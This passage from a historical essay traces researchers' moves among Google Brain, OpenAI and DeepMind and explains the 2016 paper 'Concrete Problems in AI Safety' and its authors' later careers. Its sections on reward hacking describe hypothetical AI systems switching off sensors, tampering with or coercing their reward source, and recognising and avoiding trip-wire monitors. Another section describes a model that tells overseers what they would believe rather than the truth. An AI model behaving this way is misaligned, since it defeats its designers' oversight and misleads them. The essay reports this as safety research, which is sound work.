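Geoffrey Irving moved from Google Brain to OpenAI between 2016 and 2018. According to LawZero's *Geoffrey Irving*, he co-led Brain's N2Formal project, which trained neural networks to prove mathematical theorems, and then led the Reflection Team at OpenAI. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute recruits Google DeepMind researcher* (2024) reports that he spent two years at OpenAI. He then went to DeepMind, where he led the Scalable Alignment Team, which worked on the safety of language models and more general AI.

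In 2024 Irving joined the UK government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. He told TIME that AI companies could not easily put safety ahead of economic pressure, even if they wanted to, so he had decided to work on coordination instead. 80,000 Hours reported that by August 2026 he had left the institute and co-founded Resolution, a research organisation working on the alignment of superintelligence.

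### Moves in both directions

Two of OpenAI's founding researchers, Karpathy and Kingma, left within three years. Karpathy went to Tesla in 2017 to direct its AI work. Kingma, who had led OpenAI's basic research team, joined Brain in July 2018 and stayed at Google for six years. Both later joined Anthropic, Kingma in 2024 and Karpathy in May 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026).

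| Date | Researcher | From | To | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Sutskever | Brain | OpenAI | The group and its mission |
| March 2016 | Goodfellow | Brain | OpenAI | None found |
| By August 2016 | Amodei | Brain | OpenAI | See his later career |
| By early 2017 | Bulatov | Brain | OpenAI | None found |
| March 2017 | Goodfellow | OpenAI | Brain | Daily collaborators were at Brain (second-hand) |
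| 2017 or 2018 | Brown | OpenAI | Brain | None found |
| Between 2016 and 2018 | Irving | Brain | OpenAI | None found |
| July 2018 | Kingma | OpenAI | Brain | None found |
| 2018 | Brown | Brain | OpenAI | None found |
| About two years after he joined OpenAI | Irving | OpenAI | DeepMind | None found |

Returning was easy partly because leaving had not cut researchers off from their former colleagues. OpenAI promised in its announcement to collaborate freely with other institutions and strongly encouraged its researchers to publish. Goodfellow could therefore keep working with his Google colleagues while at OpenAI, and Google could judge the work he did there. California law also helped because it makes most noncompete agreements unenforceable. The founding team had promised to ignore counteroffers, but that hardly restricted Kingma when he took a new job two and a half years later.

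Google was willing to rehire people who had left. It gave Goodfellow a research group to lead when he returned, and DeepMind hired him in 2022 after he left Apple. A researcher Google valued risked less by trying OpenAI in 2016 than one might expect from the rivalry between the companies.

The table lists six moves to OpenAI and four to Google, and Olah's move from Brain to OpenAI makes it seven to four. These are prominent people whose careers are easy to follow, so the ratio is not a reliable estimate for researchers in general, but it does show that people moved in both directions. Brain still lost more of these researchers to OpenAI than it gained. Sutskever and Amodei did not return, and Irving went back to Google but joined DeepMind. Goodfellow had worked at Brain before, so Kingma was its only lasting gain from OpenAI in this group.

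## The 2016 paper on concrete safety problems

In June 2016, shortly before Amodei left Brain for OpenAI, he, Olah and four co-authors published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on how AI systems might cause accidents. The paper defines an accident as unintended harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. They express strong support for work on privacy, security and fairness, but set those subjects aside to concentrate on accidents.

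"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" distinguishes three ways an accident can begin. The designer may choose the wrong objective function, the formula for scoring performance that the system is trained to maximise. The objective may be right but impractical to check often, for instance because a person has to judge every result. Or the system may do damage despite having the right objective, because it is still learning or has learned from the wrong data.

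The paper derives five research problems from these and illustrates them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. Most of the discussion concerns reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method in which DeepMind specialised. Amodei and Olah expected accidents to matter more as reinforcement learning programs moved from games to machinery. A mistake by a program that runs an industrial process may do irreversible harm, while a mistake by a speech recogniser produces a wrong word.

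### Side effects

Suppose a robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room, and a vase stands in its path. The reward is the same whether or not the vase breaks, so if going around takes longer, the robot will probably knock it over. The designer could subtract points for broken vases, but would also have to account for the walls, the electrical sockets and everything else in the room.

One remedy is a general penalty for changing the environment. Amodei and colleagues describe it mostly in words; written out in full, the robot would maximise

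*score* = *R* − *λ* · *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀)

Here *R* is the reward for the task, *s*₀ is the room's initial state, *s*ᵢ is its current state, and *d* measures the difference between them. The number *λ* sets the weight of the robot's penalty for change.

In an example with invented numbers, delivering the box earns 10 points and each step subtracts 1. The straight route takes 4 steps and breaks the vase, while the detour takes 6. The number of changed objects, *d*, is 1 if only the box has moved and 2 if the vase has also broken.

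| *λ* | Straight route, vase broken | Detour, vase intact | Standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | −4 | −1 | 0 |

The robot breaks the vase if the penalty is zero or small, and does nothing if the penalty is large, because moving the box also counts as a change. It behaves properly only if *λ* is between 2 and 4, and the designer of a real robot would not know those limits in advance.

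Worse, the penalty would make the robot resist any change to the room, whoever or whatever caused it. Suppose *λ* is 3 and someone else in the office moves a chair. The room now differs from its starting state by one more object, so the robot loses 3 points. If putting the chair back takes one step, the robot gains a net 2 points by undoing that person's work.

A better version compares the present room with the room as it would be now if the robot had stood still throughout. The chair has moved in both, so it no longer counts. But standing still can do harm, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it. The result also depends on how the designer describes the room. A spinning fan counts as constant change if the description includes the angle of its blades, but not if it records only that the fan is on.

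The paper also considers penalising a robot's influence, so that it would not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics even if it had no use for the water there. An existing measure called empowerment captures something like this. It is the largest amount of information that the robot's possible actions could carry about what happens next:

*E* = max *I*(actions; future state)

A robot locked in a small room has low empowerment, and one with a key has more. But empowerment measures how precisely the robot can control its environment and doesn't account for the size of the consequences. A button that cuts power to a million homes counts as only one bit (log₂ 2), because the robot can either press it or not. Penalizing empowerment could also reward the robot for smashing a vase now, since that removes the option of smashing it later.

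### Reward hacking

A side effect is damage that the objective does not penalize. In reward hacking, the system scores well on the objective by doing something its designer would not accept. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can switch off its camera, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans up can make more messes.

This had already happened in real systems. In one experiment, a program that improved circuits by trial and selection was supposed to produce one that kept time, but it produced a radio that picked up the regular signals of a nearby computer. Reinforcement learning programs had also won video games by exploiting glitches.

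Amodei and Olah argued that such cases had common causes that researchers could study, rather than treating them as separate mistakes by careless designers. One cause is that a robot can't directly observe whether an office is clean, only what its sensors detect, so the designer has to reward an imperfect sign of success. Another is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once people make it a target. A cleaner who uses more bleach has usually cleaned more, but a robot rewarded for using bleach can pour it down the drain. The most troublesome cause is that some physical device has to calculate the reward, and a sufficiently capable robot could tamper with that device. If a person supplies the reward, the robot has a reason to coerce that person.

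One proposed defence is the trip wire, a weakness that the designer deliberately leaves in place and monitors. If the robot exploits it, an alarm goes off and the system shuts down. A trip wire may reveal reward hacking, but it doesn't cure it. It works best on less capable systems, because a more capable one might recognise the trap, avoid it and cheat somewhere else. A simpler defence is to cap the total reward, which stops a robot from chasing an enormous but unlikely payoff. The cap doesn't stop the robot from switching off its camera, because it can still reach the cap with the camera off.

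### Scalable oversight

Sometimes the designer knows what a good result is, but checking for it takes too long to do every time. The best test of a cleaning robot might be to let the office's users inspect its work for several hours and report how satisfied they are. Nobody can do that for each of the thousands of attempts the robot needs in order to learn. The designer therefore relies on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, and these make both side effects and reward hacking more likely.

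The paper's main proposal is to show the robot its true reward on only a small share of its attempts. Suppose it cleans the office 1,000 times and a person grades 100 of them. An ordinary learning program could learn only from those 100, so it would learn slowly. A second model could instead use the 100 graded attempts to learn to predict grades for the other 900, and the robot could learn from those predictions too, giving less weight to the uncertain ones. The robot could also ask for grades on the attempts that would teach it most. As a first test, the authors suggested hiding the reward on 90 per cent of attempts at a simple task such as balancing a pole.

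The predicted grade is only an approximation. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" warns elsewhere that a reward function learned by a neural network may give absurdly high scores to some unusual inputs, and a robot that maximises the prediction will tend to find them. Using predicted grades to reduce the need for thorough grading can therefore bring back reward hacking. The paper expresses the hope that occasional thorough grading would limit this, since hiding dirt under the rug would break the connection between the user's quick reaction and the thorough grade.

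This part of the paper led most directly to later work at OpenAI, where several of its authors trained models using people's comparisons of the models' behaviour.

### Safe exploration

A program that learns by trial and error has to try actions whose results it cannot predict. In an Atari game, the worst outcome is a lost life, but the paper's cleaning robot could do real damage, for example by trying a wet mop on an electrical outlet.

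A common method at the time was to let the program take its best known action most of the time and a random one occasionally. If it acts at random on one step in ten, and one of its 20 possible actions is disastrous, it will choose the disaster by chance on

1/10 × 1/20 = 1/200

of its steps, or about once every 200 steps. That is tolerable for a game but not for a robot helicopter, which cannot learn anything after it has hit the ground. Engineers often dealt with this by programming the helicopter to climb whenever it flew too low. Such rules suffice when the engineers can list everything that might go wrong, which would be much harder for a program in charge of a power grid.

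The robot could do its dangerous learning in a simulator. But no simulator reproduces a complicated place completely, so the robot would still have to explore in the real office, where it might meet a hazard the simulator left out. A person could approve risky actions there, but the robot might need to try too many, too quickly, for anyone to keep up. Researchers had studied safe exploration more than the other four problems, so this section of the paper is largely a review.

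### Changes in the data

The fifth problem, robustness to distributional shift, concerns systems that encounter conditions unlike those in their training. A robot trained to clean factory floors may use chemicals too harsh for an office. If it has never seen a pet, it may try to wash one with soap. The paper's main concern is that such systems are often as confident when they are wrong as when they are right, so nobody receives a warning.

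Speech recognition gives a simple case. Suppose a recogniser gets 5 per cent of words wrong in clean recordings and 40 per cent wrong in noisy ones, and that 90 per cent of its training data are clean. Its average error is then

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40% = 8.5%

If half the recordings are noisy once people start using it, the average rises to

0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 40% = 22.5%

although the recogniser itself hasn't changed.

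Importance weighting, an established remedy, corrects for the difference by multiplying the weight of each training example *x* by *p*\*(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*), where *p*₀ is how common such examples were in training and *p*\* is how common they are in use. Here, every clean recording counts 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 times and every noisy one 0.5/0.1 = 5 times. The weighted average error is 22.5 per cent, so the designer would know what error rate to expect in use and could retrain the system accordingly.

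The method becomes unreliable when the two sets of conditions differ greatly. If only one training recording in a thousand had been noisy, each noisy one would count 500 times, and the estimate would depend on a handful of recordings. The method also assumes that the right answer for a given input stays the same, which a designer cannot check without labelled data from the new conditions. If that assumption is false, the system fails without warning, which the method was meant to prevent.

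### How Amodei and Olah made the paper

Amodei described the paper's origins in two very different tones. In an August 2016 interview for the Future of Life Institute, which supports research on the dangers of powerful technology, he traced his interest to failures he had seen at work (Conn, 2016). Speech recognisers that did well with unaccented American speakers did terribly with accents or background noise. Google's photo software had labelled Black people as gorillas, partly because its training data contained too few dark-skinned people. He had looked for earlier research on such failures and found it scattered across fields whose researchers took little notice of one another's work.

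Years later, in the founders' conversation published by Anthropic, he said he had started the paper to put off another project, which he had since forgotten. He and Olah wanted to write down the open problems in AI safety and connect them to the machine learning of the time, because people usually discussed the subject in very abstract terms. This is compatible with his earlier account, in which he explained his scientific reasons to outsiders.

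He had also read Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned for years about machines more intelligent than people. He found their work thought-provoking but wanted to work on systems that existed or soon would. The paper was meant to sit between their long-range arguments and the scattered technical literature.

Olah remembers the paper as "almost a kind of political project". A transcript of the conversation does not label the speakers, but this account comes right after Amodei's remark that "Chris knows the story". Olah said many researchers did not take safety seriously, so the aim was to collect problems that people would accept as reasonable, many of them already in the literature, and to find credible authors at several institutions. His talks with 20 researchers at Brain were part of this effort.

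"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had six authors from four institutions. Amodei, Olah and Dan Mané worked at Brain, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford, Paul Christiano at the University of California, Berkeley, and John Schulman at OpenAI. Amodei and Olah contributed equally. Christiano had a grant from the Future of Life Institute and did a small part of his work on the paper at OpenAI.

The sources that the authors cite show that much of the content came from outside Brain.

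| Problem | Main earlier work |
|---|---|
| Side effects | Informal writing on "reduced impact" in 2012 by Stuart Armstrong, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute |
| Reward hacking | Mostly theoretical papers on agents that tamper with their own reward, and studies of online advertising |
| Scalable oversight | An informal essay by Christiano |
| Safe exploration | A large technical literature, with two recent surveys |
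| Changes in the data | Statistics and econometrics, and Amodei's speech recognition research from his time at Baidu |

Brain mainly contributed half of the authors, including the two who led the work, and its good reputation among other machine learning researchers. The reputation probably mattered more. Armstrong had raised the problem of side effects four years earlier, but he worked at an institute that few engineers followed.

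It is unclear how much resistance there was inside Google. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" thanks the Brain team for a supportive environment and for encouraging publication, and it lists Jeff Dean and Greg Corrado among the people who helped. But acknowledgements are usually polite, and the 20 conversations suggest that support had to be won. Still, with Dean and Corrado involved, the paper is unlikely to have surprised the group's leaders. Sutskever, by then at OpenAI, gave detailed comments, as did Shane Legg of DeepMind. Jared Kaplan, a physicist who later co-founded Anthropic, took part in discussions.

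### Google's announcement and OpenAI's

Olah (2016) announced the paper on Google's research blog on 22 June, in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*. He began with the company's belief that AI would be overwhelmingly beneficial. He wrote that most earlier discussion of safety had been "very hypothetical and speculative", and described the five problems as "minor issues today" that would matter for future systems. This wording suited a company already selling products based on neural networks. It was milder than what Amodei said two months later, when he illustrated one of the five problems with the photo software's racist error.

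*Concrete AI safety problems*, an OpenAI post by Christiano and Brockman dated 21 June 2016, credits Google Brain researchers with leading the work. Christiano and Brockman noted that many machine learning researchers wondered how much safety research anyone could do yet. They answered that the problems were practical enough for OpenAI to have built some of them into Gym, its collection of test environments for reinforcement learning.

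One of Anthropic's founders later called "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" the first mainstream paper on AI safety. According to MIT Technology Review, it came out later in the same month as a safety paper from Google's DeepMind. OpenAI mentions a recent safety paper by DeepMind and the Future of Humanity Institute, which is probably the same DeepMind paper.

### Early praise and objections

Two months after publication, Amodei said the response had been more positive than he expected. As evidence, he quoted Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI and a critic of warnings about superintelligence, who had said that the right people were asking the right questions. MIT Technology Review printed the rest of the remark: "As for the right answers—time will tell." Etzioni thought the problems were now specific enough to study but did not yet know whether the experiments would be useful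 in practice.

Some of the warmest praise came from people close to the authors. Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, called the paper a milestone relevant to both near-term and long-term safety. She had commented on it in detail before publication, and her article's publisher, the Future of Life Institute, had funded Christiano. Karnofsky (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a post with the same title as the paper, recommended it on behalf of the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, and disclosed that four of the paper's authors were the organisation's friends and technical advisers. These endorsements show that people already committed to AI safety welcomed the paper, but not that it persuaded anyone else.

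Other machine learning researchers questioned whether such work was worth doing yet. Andrew Ng, who had helped start Brain and was then at Baidu, had compared worrying about the long-term dangers of AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. According to Conn, who watched that summer's White House meetings on AI, researchers often insisted on discussing only short-term issues, then described problems of control and transparency in their own work. Amodei said he had met nobody who opposed all research on unintended behaviour. His interviewer, Seth Baum, suggested that indifference might be the bigger obstacle, since engineers might agree politely and leave the subject to somebody else. Amodei replied that this was fine as long as enough researchers took it up.

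The disagreement within the older safety community was about method, and Amodei stated it most plainly. He accepted that an extremely powerful system with one of these five faults could produce the disasters Bostrom described, but he wanted to test ideas on existing systems, see which parts of a problem appeared, and try again. Amodei and colleagues had described the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, as more philosophical and little concerned with modern machine learning. That year MIRI presented its own machine learning agenda, which assumed that future general AI might resemble current systems. Its list of problems also included side effects, but MIRI asked how these problems would appear in highly capable systems.

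That difference matters because experiments on weak systems may not reveal how strong ones fail. Testing a trip wire on a 2016 robot, for example, could show that the alarm works, but not whether a system capable of recognising the trap would avoid it. Amodei later conceded part of this point. In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), he said that existing models now had some of the properties that worried him about future ones, and that this might not have been true five years earlier, around the time he first recommended experiments.

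On the forum LessWrong, where many of Yudkowsky's readers gathered, the reaction was mild. In *[LINK] Concrete problems in AI safety*, one commenter liked that the robot's failures did not resemble the *Terminator* films, because more people might then take the failures seriously. The discussion soon moved on to whether anyone could keep a superintelligent program locked inside a computer.

A later criticism was that the paper defined accidents too narrowly. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of the five problems with real cases to identify what the original descriptions leave out. The 2016 definition treats an accident as a technical failure to achieve what the designer had in mind. Applied to Google's photo software, this definition draws attention to missing training data, but not to who tested the product before release or whether the people it insulted had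 any say.

### Olah's later verdict

In the conversation published by Anthropic, Olah was more critical of the paper than most of its early readers had been. He said its list of problems "hasn't held up that well" and that they were not really the right ones, but he thought the paper had been "a pretty important moment" in building consensus that the danger was real.

The side effects problem best supports his criticism of the list. The vase was in danger because the robot had no common sense, which Amodei said in 2016 that machine learning systems generally lacked. Anthropic's founders recall that they later became interested in language models partly because such models would have to absorb people's unstated knowledge. A model that has read millions of pages about homes and offices does not need a formula for *d* to predict that people will object to a broken vase. It might still break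 one if its training rewards speed, but a better measure of change would not fix what the training rewards. The office robot's exploration problem has become less pressing for a similar reason, since a language model can learn from text that putting a wet mop in an electrical socket is dangerous.

Scalable oversight has lasted much better. Anthropic's founders describe a method called constitutional AI, in which a language model compares its own behaviour with a written set of principles. This takes less human time than having a person judge every answer, a problem the paper illustrated with office users spending hours on inspection. The paper's solution, a model that predicts human grades, also resembles the reward models that OpenAI later trained on human comparisons.

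Reward hacking remains a problem for the same reason. One of the founders said that if you can give an AI system data and a clear target, it will meet that target. That is encouraging if the target is right, but if it is only roughly right, a system that reliably reaches it will also find whatever the designer forgot to rule out. A reward learned from human judgements is also the kind that the 2016 paper warned might give absurdly high scores to unusual inputs. Olah's verdict therefore seems too severe on these two problems, though fair on the vase.

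His claim about consensus is stronger, although he and his colleagues are not neutral judges of their own influence. Etzioni's cautious approval is better evidence, because he had no stake in the paper and had criticised the subject before. By August 2016 Amodei had joined OpenAI and was also hearing from people who wanted to work on these problems there.

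## Where the six authors went

About a month after the Concrete Problems paper came out, Amodei joined Schulman at OpenAI. At least four of the six authors have worked there, and three have worked at Anthropic. The three who wrote the paper at Google have all left the company.

### Amodei before OpenAI

Amodei was fairly new to AI when he wrote the paper. He began his doctorate at Princeton in theoretical physics and switched to biology after his father died of a rare illness in 2006, according to Big Technology (2025). He studied how the retina sends signals to the brain and, dissatisfied with the existing sensors, helped invent a better one. He then studied proteins at Stanford that might reveal spreading cancers. He concluded that the biology was too complicated to understand without hundreds or thousands of researchers, and that AI might do their work.

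In 2014 Amodei leaned towards joining Google, but Andrew Ng, who had helped start Brain, now had $100 million from Baidu to spend on AI and encouraged him to apply there. Some of Ng's team were unsure about hiring a biologist. Greg Diamos, an early member, read the code Amodei had written at Stanford and urged them to hire him. Amodei started in November 2014 and became a lead author of the paper on Deep Speech 2, a system that did nearly as well as people on many speech recognition tests.

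Dario Amodei moved to Google in 2015, though the month is uncertain. In the founders' conversation published by Anthropic, Jack Clark, then a journalist, recalls trying to interview him at a conference that year and having to go through Google's press office. Amodei says he was a senior research scientist at Brain. He probably spent less than a year there, since he worked on Deep Speech 2 for much of 2015 and left Google in mid-2016. His time at Baidu may have shaped his thinking more. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he says he first noticed there that speech models kept improving as he and his colleagues made them larger and gave them more data.

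### Why Amodei and Olah did not join at the launch

Amodei and Olah were both on the guest list for the Menlo Park dinner in 2015. Brockman tried and failed that year to recruit Amodei and one of his housemates for OpenAI's founding team, according to a Wall Street Journal article by Keach Hagey and Berber Jin that To Vima republished. Hagey and Jin do not name the housemate, so it is unclear whether Brockman made Olah a similar offer.

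Amodei's reasons for joining OpenAI later are the best guide to why he first refused. In *#3* of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin (2017) asked him how he had ended up there. Amodei answered that OpenAI had many very talented researchers and was a good place to think about safety alongside AI research that was already under way. In December 2015 OpenAI had no research under way, and its founders did not know until launch day whether Sutskever would join. OpenAI said in its announcement only that it was "hoping to grow" into a leading institution. Amodei wanted to study safety by experimenting on working systems, and Google had many of them.

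Olah had even less reason to move. He had been at Brain for about a year, and in June 2015, a month before the dinner, he was second author of the post that introduced DeepDream, a program that made a neural network exaggerate whatever it detected in a picture. The images spread far beyond the research community. Google gave him the networks and computers he needed to study how such systems worked, and he stayed for another three years.

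### How OpenAI recruited Amodei in 2016

Daniela Amodei, Dario's younger sister, says she introduced him to Brockman. She worked at Stripe for five and a half years, and Brockman was her boss for part of that time. When he was starting OpenAI, she told him that Dario was the smartest person she knew and that he would be lucky to get him. Brockman does not mention her in his essay. By his account, he was already friends with Dario before Altman told him that the laboratory was going ahead. Daniela may have introduced the two men a little earlier than she remembers, or she may have recommended Dario as a recruit when Brockman already knew him through her.

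The friendship continued at a group house on Delano Avenue in San Francisco, where the Amodeis lived with Holden Karnofsky, Daniela's fiancé. When Karnofsky recommended the Concrete Problems paper in June 2016, his ties to one of its lead authors therefore went well beyond an ordinary professional friendship. Hagey and Jin describe an argument at the house early that year. Brockman thought the makers of AI should tell all 300 million Americans what was coming. Amodei and Karnofsky doubted it was wise to broadcast the boldest predictions, and Amodei wanted to tell the government first. Brockman later saw this as a basic difference between OpenAI and Anthropic, but Amodei still joined him within months of the argument.

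Business Today, citing the New Yorker, gives a different account, in which Altman recruited Amodei over dinner at an Indian restaurant in 2016. The account omits Baidu and Google, going straight from Amodei's cancer research at Stanford to OpenAI, so it is unreliable as a summary of his career, though the dinner may well have happened.

These accounts differ mainly in whom they credit, and could all be true. Daniela could have made the introduction, Brockman kept up the friendship and Altman made the final approach. But Amodei had refused Brockman once before, when the two were already friends, so friendship alone doesn't explain why he said yes in 2016. By then OpenAI had a staff. When Amodei explained his decision to Wiblin, he mentioned the researchers and no recruiter, and he had not yet fallen out with Altman and Brockman. The later accounts date from when the three men ran rival companies.

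Amodei told Wiblin that he joined OpenAI around July 2016. When he left, OpenAI (2020) wrote that he had been there "nearly five years", but in the same announcement Altman thanked him for four and a half years, which agrees with Amodei's date.

### OpenAI's first safety team

For about a year, OpenAI's technical safety team consisted of Concrete Problems authors. In July 2017, when OpenAI had about 55 employees, Amodei said that the team so far was himself and Christiano, and that a third person would join in a few weeks. Christiano had first worked at OpenAI as an intern during his doctorate at Berkeley, and OpenAI announced early in 2017 that he had joined full-time.

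Amodei hoped to use Universe, OpenAI's software for training programs on browser games, to study one of the paper's problems, changes in the data. The web had perhaps a hundred racing games, so he could train a program on one, move it to another and watch how it misbehaved. But Universe operated each game through a remote connection to a browser, and the many copies of the program ran out of step, which made learning much harder than OpenAI had expected. Amodei called the project "a little bit ahead of its time". By the time of the interview, OpenAI was replacing Universe with a version that kept the copies in step.

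He and Christiano had more success with another of the paper's problems, scalable oversight. With colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, they trained programs by having people compare short clips of the programs' behaviour. Amodei did not think disaster was likely. He told Wiblin there might be a better than even chance that the way to make AGI safe would become clear as researchers got closer to building it. He compared his work to installing a fire alarm, which is sensible even if there is never a fire.

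Dario Amodei's job at OpenAI soon grew beyond safety. He became research director, then vice president of research after asking Altman for the promotion in 2019, and led the development of the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. According to To Vima, he considered quitting as early as 2017, when OpenAI's leaders briefly discussed selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. He left at the end of 2020 to found Anthropic and is still its chief executive. Fortune (2026) attributes the split partly to his worries about scaling ChatGPT, which must be a mistake, because OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until November 2022.

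### Olah

Olah has no university degree. In his first year at university in Toronto, police raided the home of a man he knew slightly from a community workshop, mistook the man's hobby chemistry for bomb-making and charged him. Olah attended the bail hearings, then took a year off to attend the trial, where the man was acquitted. He tells the story in 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*. In 2012 he won a Thiel Fellowship, which gave him $100,000 to work on whatever he liked for two years. He says the money mattered less than the approval that came with it, because the adults in his life stopped objecting.

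He had met Amodei and the physicist Jared Kaplan on a visit to California when he was 19, well before any of them worked at the same lab. In his early work he explained machine learning with unusually good diagrams. He thought there were better researchers and better illustrators, but that for a while he may have been the best in the world at combining research and illustration.

After four years at Brain, Olah moved to OpenAI in 2018 and led its interpretability team, which studied what happens inside neural networks. He left in December 2020 to help found Anthropic, where he still leads that research. In May 2026 he spoke at the presentation of Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI. Business Today reported that, around the same time, he was helping to write the document that sets out how Claude should behave.

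"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" does not include interpretability among its five problems, and mentions the transparency of complicated systems only in a short list of related subjects left to other researchers. Olah was already working on interpretability when he helped write the paper, and he seems to have treated the paper as a way to win support for safety research in general rather than as a plan for his own research.

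### Schulman

Schulman stayed at OpenAI for almost nine years, longer than any of his co-authors. He worked mainly on reinforcement learning and on training language models with human feedback, and led safety research only near the end. Jan Leike, who led the team on long-term risks, left in May 2024. Schulman then became head of alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, and OpenAI appointed him to its new safety committee later that month, according to *Only 4 of OpenAI’s 11 Founders Are Still With the Company* (2024).

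Schulman moved to Anthropic in August 2024, saying he wanted to focus on alignment and return to technical work. He left after about six months to become chief scientist at Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by Mira Murati, who had taken on much of OpenAI's research management in the reorganisation after Amodei left. Although Schulman co-wrote the 2016 paper, he did not move to Anthropic as part of a group. He arrived more than three years after the company's founding and had no part in its first agenda.

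### Christiano

Christiano left OpenAI in early 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit. Its first report, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), by Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, addresses the hardest part of scalable oversight, which is judging work that a person cannot check even with plenty of time.

They imagine an AI system guarding a diamond, which its owner watches through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the lens. The system may have information showing that the diamond is gone, so the owner wants to train it to answer questions truthfully. But people have to label the training examples. A system that answers from its own information will match their labels in every case they can judge correctly, but so will a system that predicts what a person looking at the camera image would say. Training on those cases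 can't distinguish the two systems, because their answers differ only when the camera image is misleading, which is when the owner most needs the truth. The cleaning robot that hides dirt under a rug is a simpler case of the same problem.

ARC also tested new language models for dangerous abilities, and the group that ran the tests later became a separate organisation, METR. Christiano also continued to work with Amodei. In the founders' conversation, one speaker, apparently Amodei, recalls that he and Christiano talked in late 2022 about capping the size of models until researchers had solved certain safety problems. They thought it odd to set a single cap that somebody would later have to lift, so they replaced it with a series of thresholds. At each one, a company would test its model for dangerous abilities and strengthen its precautions. They thought competitors would be less willing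 to copy a rule that came from Anthropic, so Christiano developed the idea independently. Anthropic published its own version, the Responsible Scaling Policy, within a month or two after he announced his.

Christiano also served on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's board, but left in April 2024 when he became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. The government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. It is unclear whether he still worked there in late 2026.

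### Steinhardt and Mané

Steinhardt finished his doctorate at Stanford in 2018 and joined the faculty at Berkeley the next year. Of the six, he has probably followed the original list most closely. Much of his research concerns models given data unlike their training data, and he has also run experiments on reward hacking.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained neural networks of different sizes on objectives that were slightly wrong. In one simulation, the network controlled some of the cars joining a motorway. The designer wanted short journeys but rewarded a high average speed. A small network merged its cars into the traffic as intended. A larger one learned to stop a car on the slip road, which blocked the cars behind it and kept those already on the motorway moving fast. The larger network did better on the measured objective but worse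 on the real one, a risk described in the 2016 paper.

In 2021 Steinhardt and Schulman also wrote a successor to the 2016 list, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, with Dan Hendrycks and Nicholas Carlini. It groups its problems under robustness, monitoring, alignment and risks from the wider systems in which people use AI. Monitoring includes searching models for hidden functions, which had no heading of its own in the 2016 list. In 2024 Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann founded Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that builds public tools for examining AI systems, which brought his work closer to Olah's.

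Much less is known about Mané, an engineer at Brain who worked on TensorBoard, a program that displays how a neural network's training is going. Mané, who now uses the first name Dandelion, later left Google and in 2018 helped start SourceCred, a project that scores people's contributions to open-source software so that communities can reward them. People have an incentive to do whatever raises such a score, so SourceCred had to deal with a form of reward hacking. There is no sign that Mané published further research on AI safety.

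### Who kept working on the five problems

| Author | Post in June 2016 | Later posts | Main safety work after the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Google Brain | OpenAI, 2016 to 2020; Anthropic from 2021 | Learning from human feedback; Anthropic's safety policy |
| Chris Olah | Google Brain | OpenAI, 2018 to 2020; Anthropic from 2021 | Interpretability |
| John Schulman | OpenAI | Anthropic, 2024 to 2025; Thinking Machines Lab from 2025 | Learning from human feedback |
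| Paul Christiano | UC Berkeley, doctoral student | OpenAI to 2021; ARC from 2021; US AI Safety Institute from 2024 | Scalable oversight; testing for dangerous abilities |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Stanford, doctoral student | UC Berkeley from 2019; Transluce from 2024 | Changes in the data; reward hacking |
| Dan Mané | Google Brain | SourceCred from 2018 | None found |

The paper lists only three of its six authors as Google staff. None of the others is known to have worked at Google before or since. People often call it a Google Brain paper, which fairly describes who led it, but the three outside authors did at least as much of the later research on its five problems.

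The six authors gave some of the paper's problems more attention than others. Amodei, Christiano and Schulman all worked on scalable oversight, and Steinhardt worked on reward hacking and changes in the data. Amodei helped write one later study of safe exploration, which OpenAI published in 2019, and none of the six made side effects a main subject. This roughly matches Olah's later view that the list of problems had not held up well, although people also choose problems according to the systems they have. OpenAI and Anthropic turned to language models, which rarely cause physical side effects such as knocking over a vase.

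The three Google authors also differ in how much research they could have taken from Brain. Amodei was there only briefly, and Mané left the field. Olah spent four years there and continued the same line of research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, the clearest case of a research programme moving from Google to both companies.

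## The Google Brain Residency as a route into safety research

Olah joined Brain without a degree, but few people from outside machine learning could have done the same. In October 2015 Google opened the year-long Brain Residency, a more regular way in. *Google Brain Residency Program* (Dean and Phillips, 2017) reports that the first residents arrived in June 2016, the month the Concrete Problems paper came out. At least two members of that first class later worked on safety at OpenAI or Anthropic, but overall the residency led more clearly to research on making AI more capable.

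### How the programme worked

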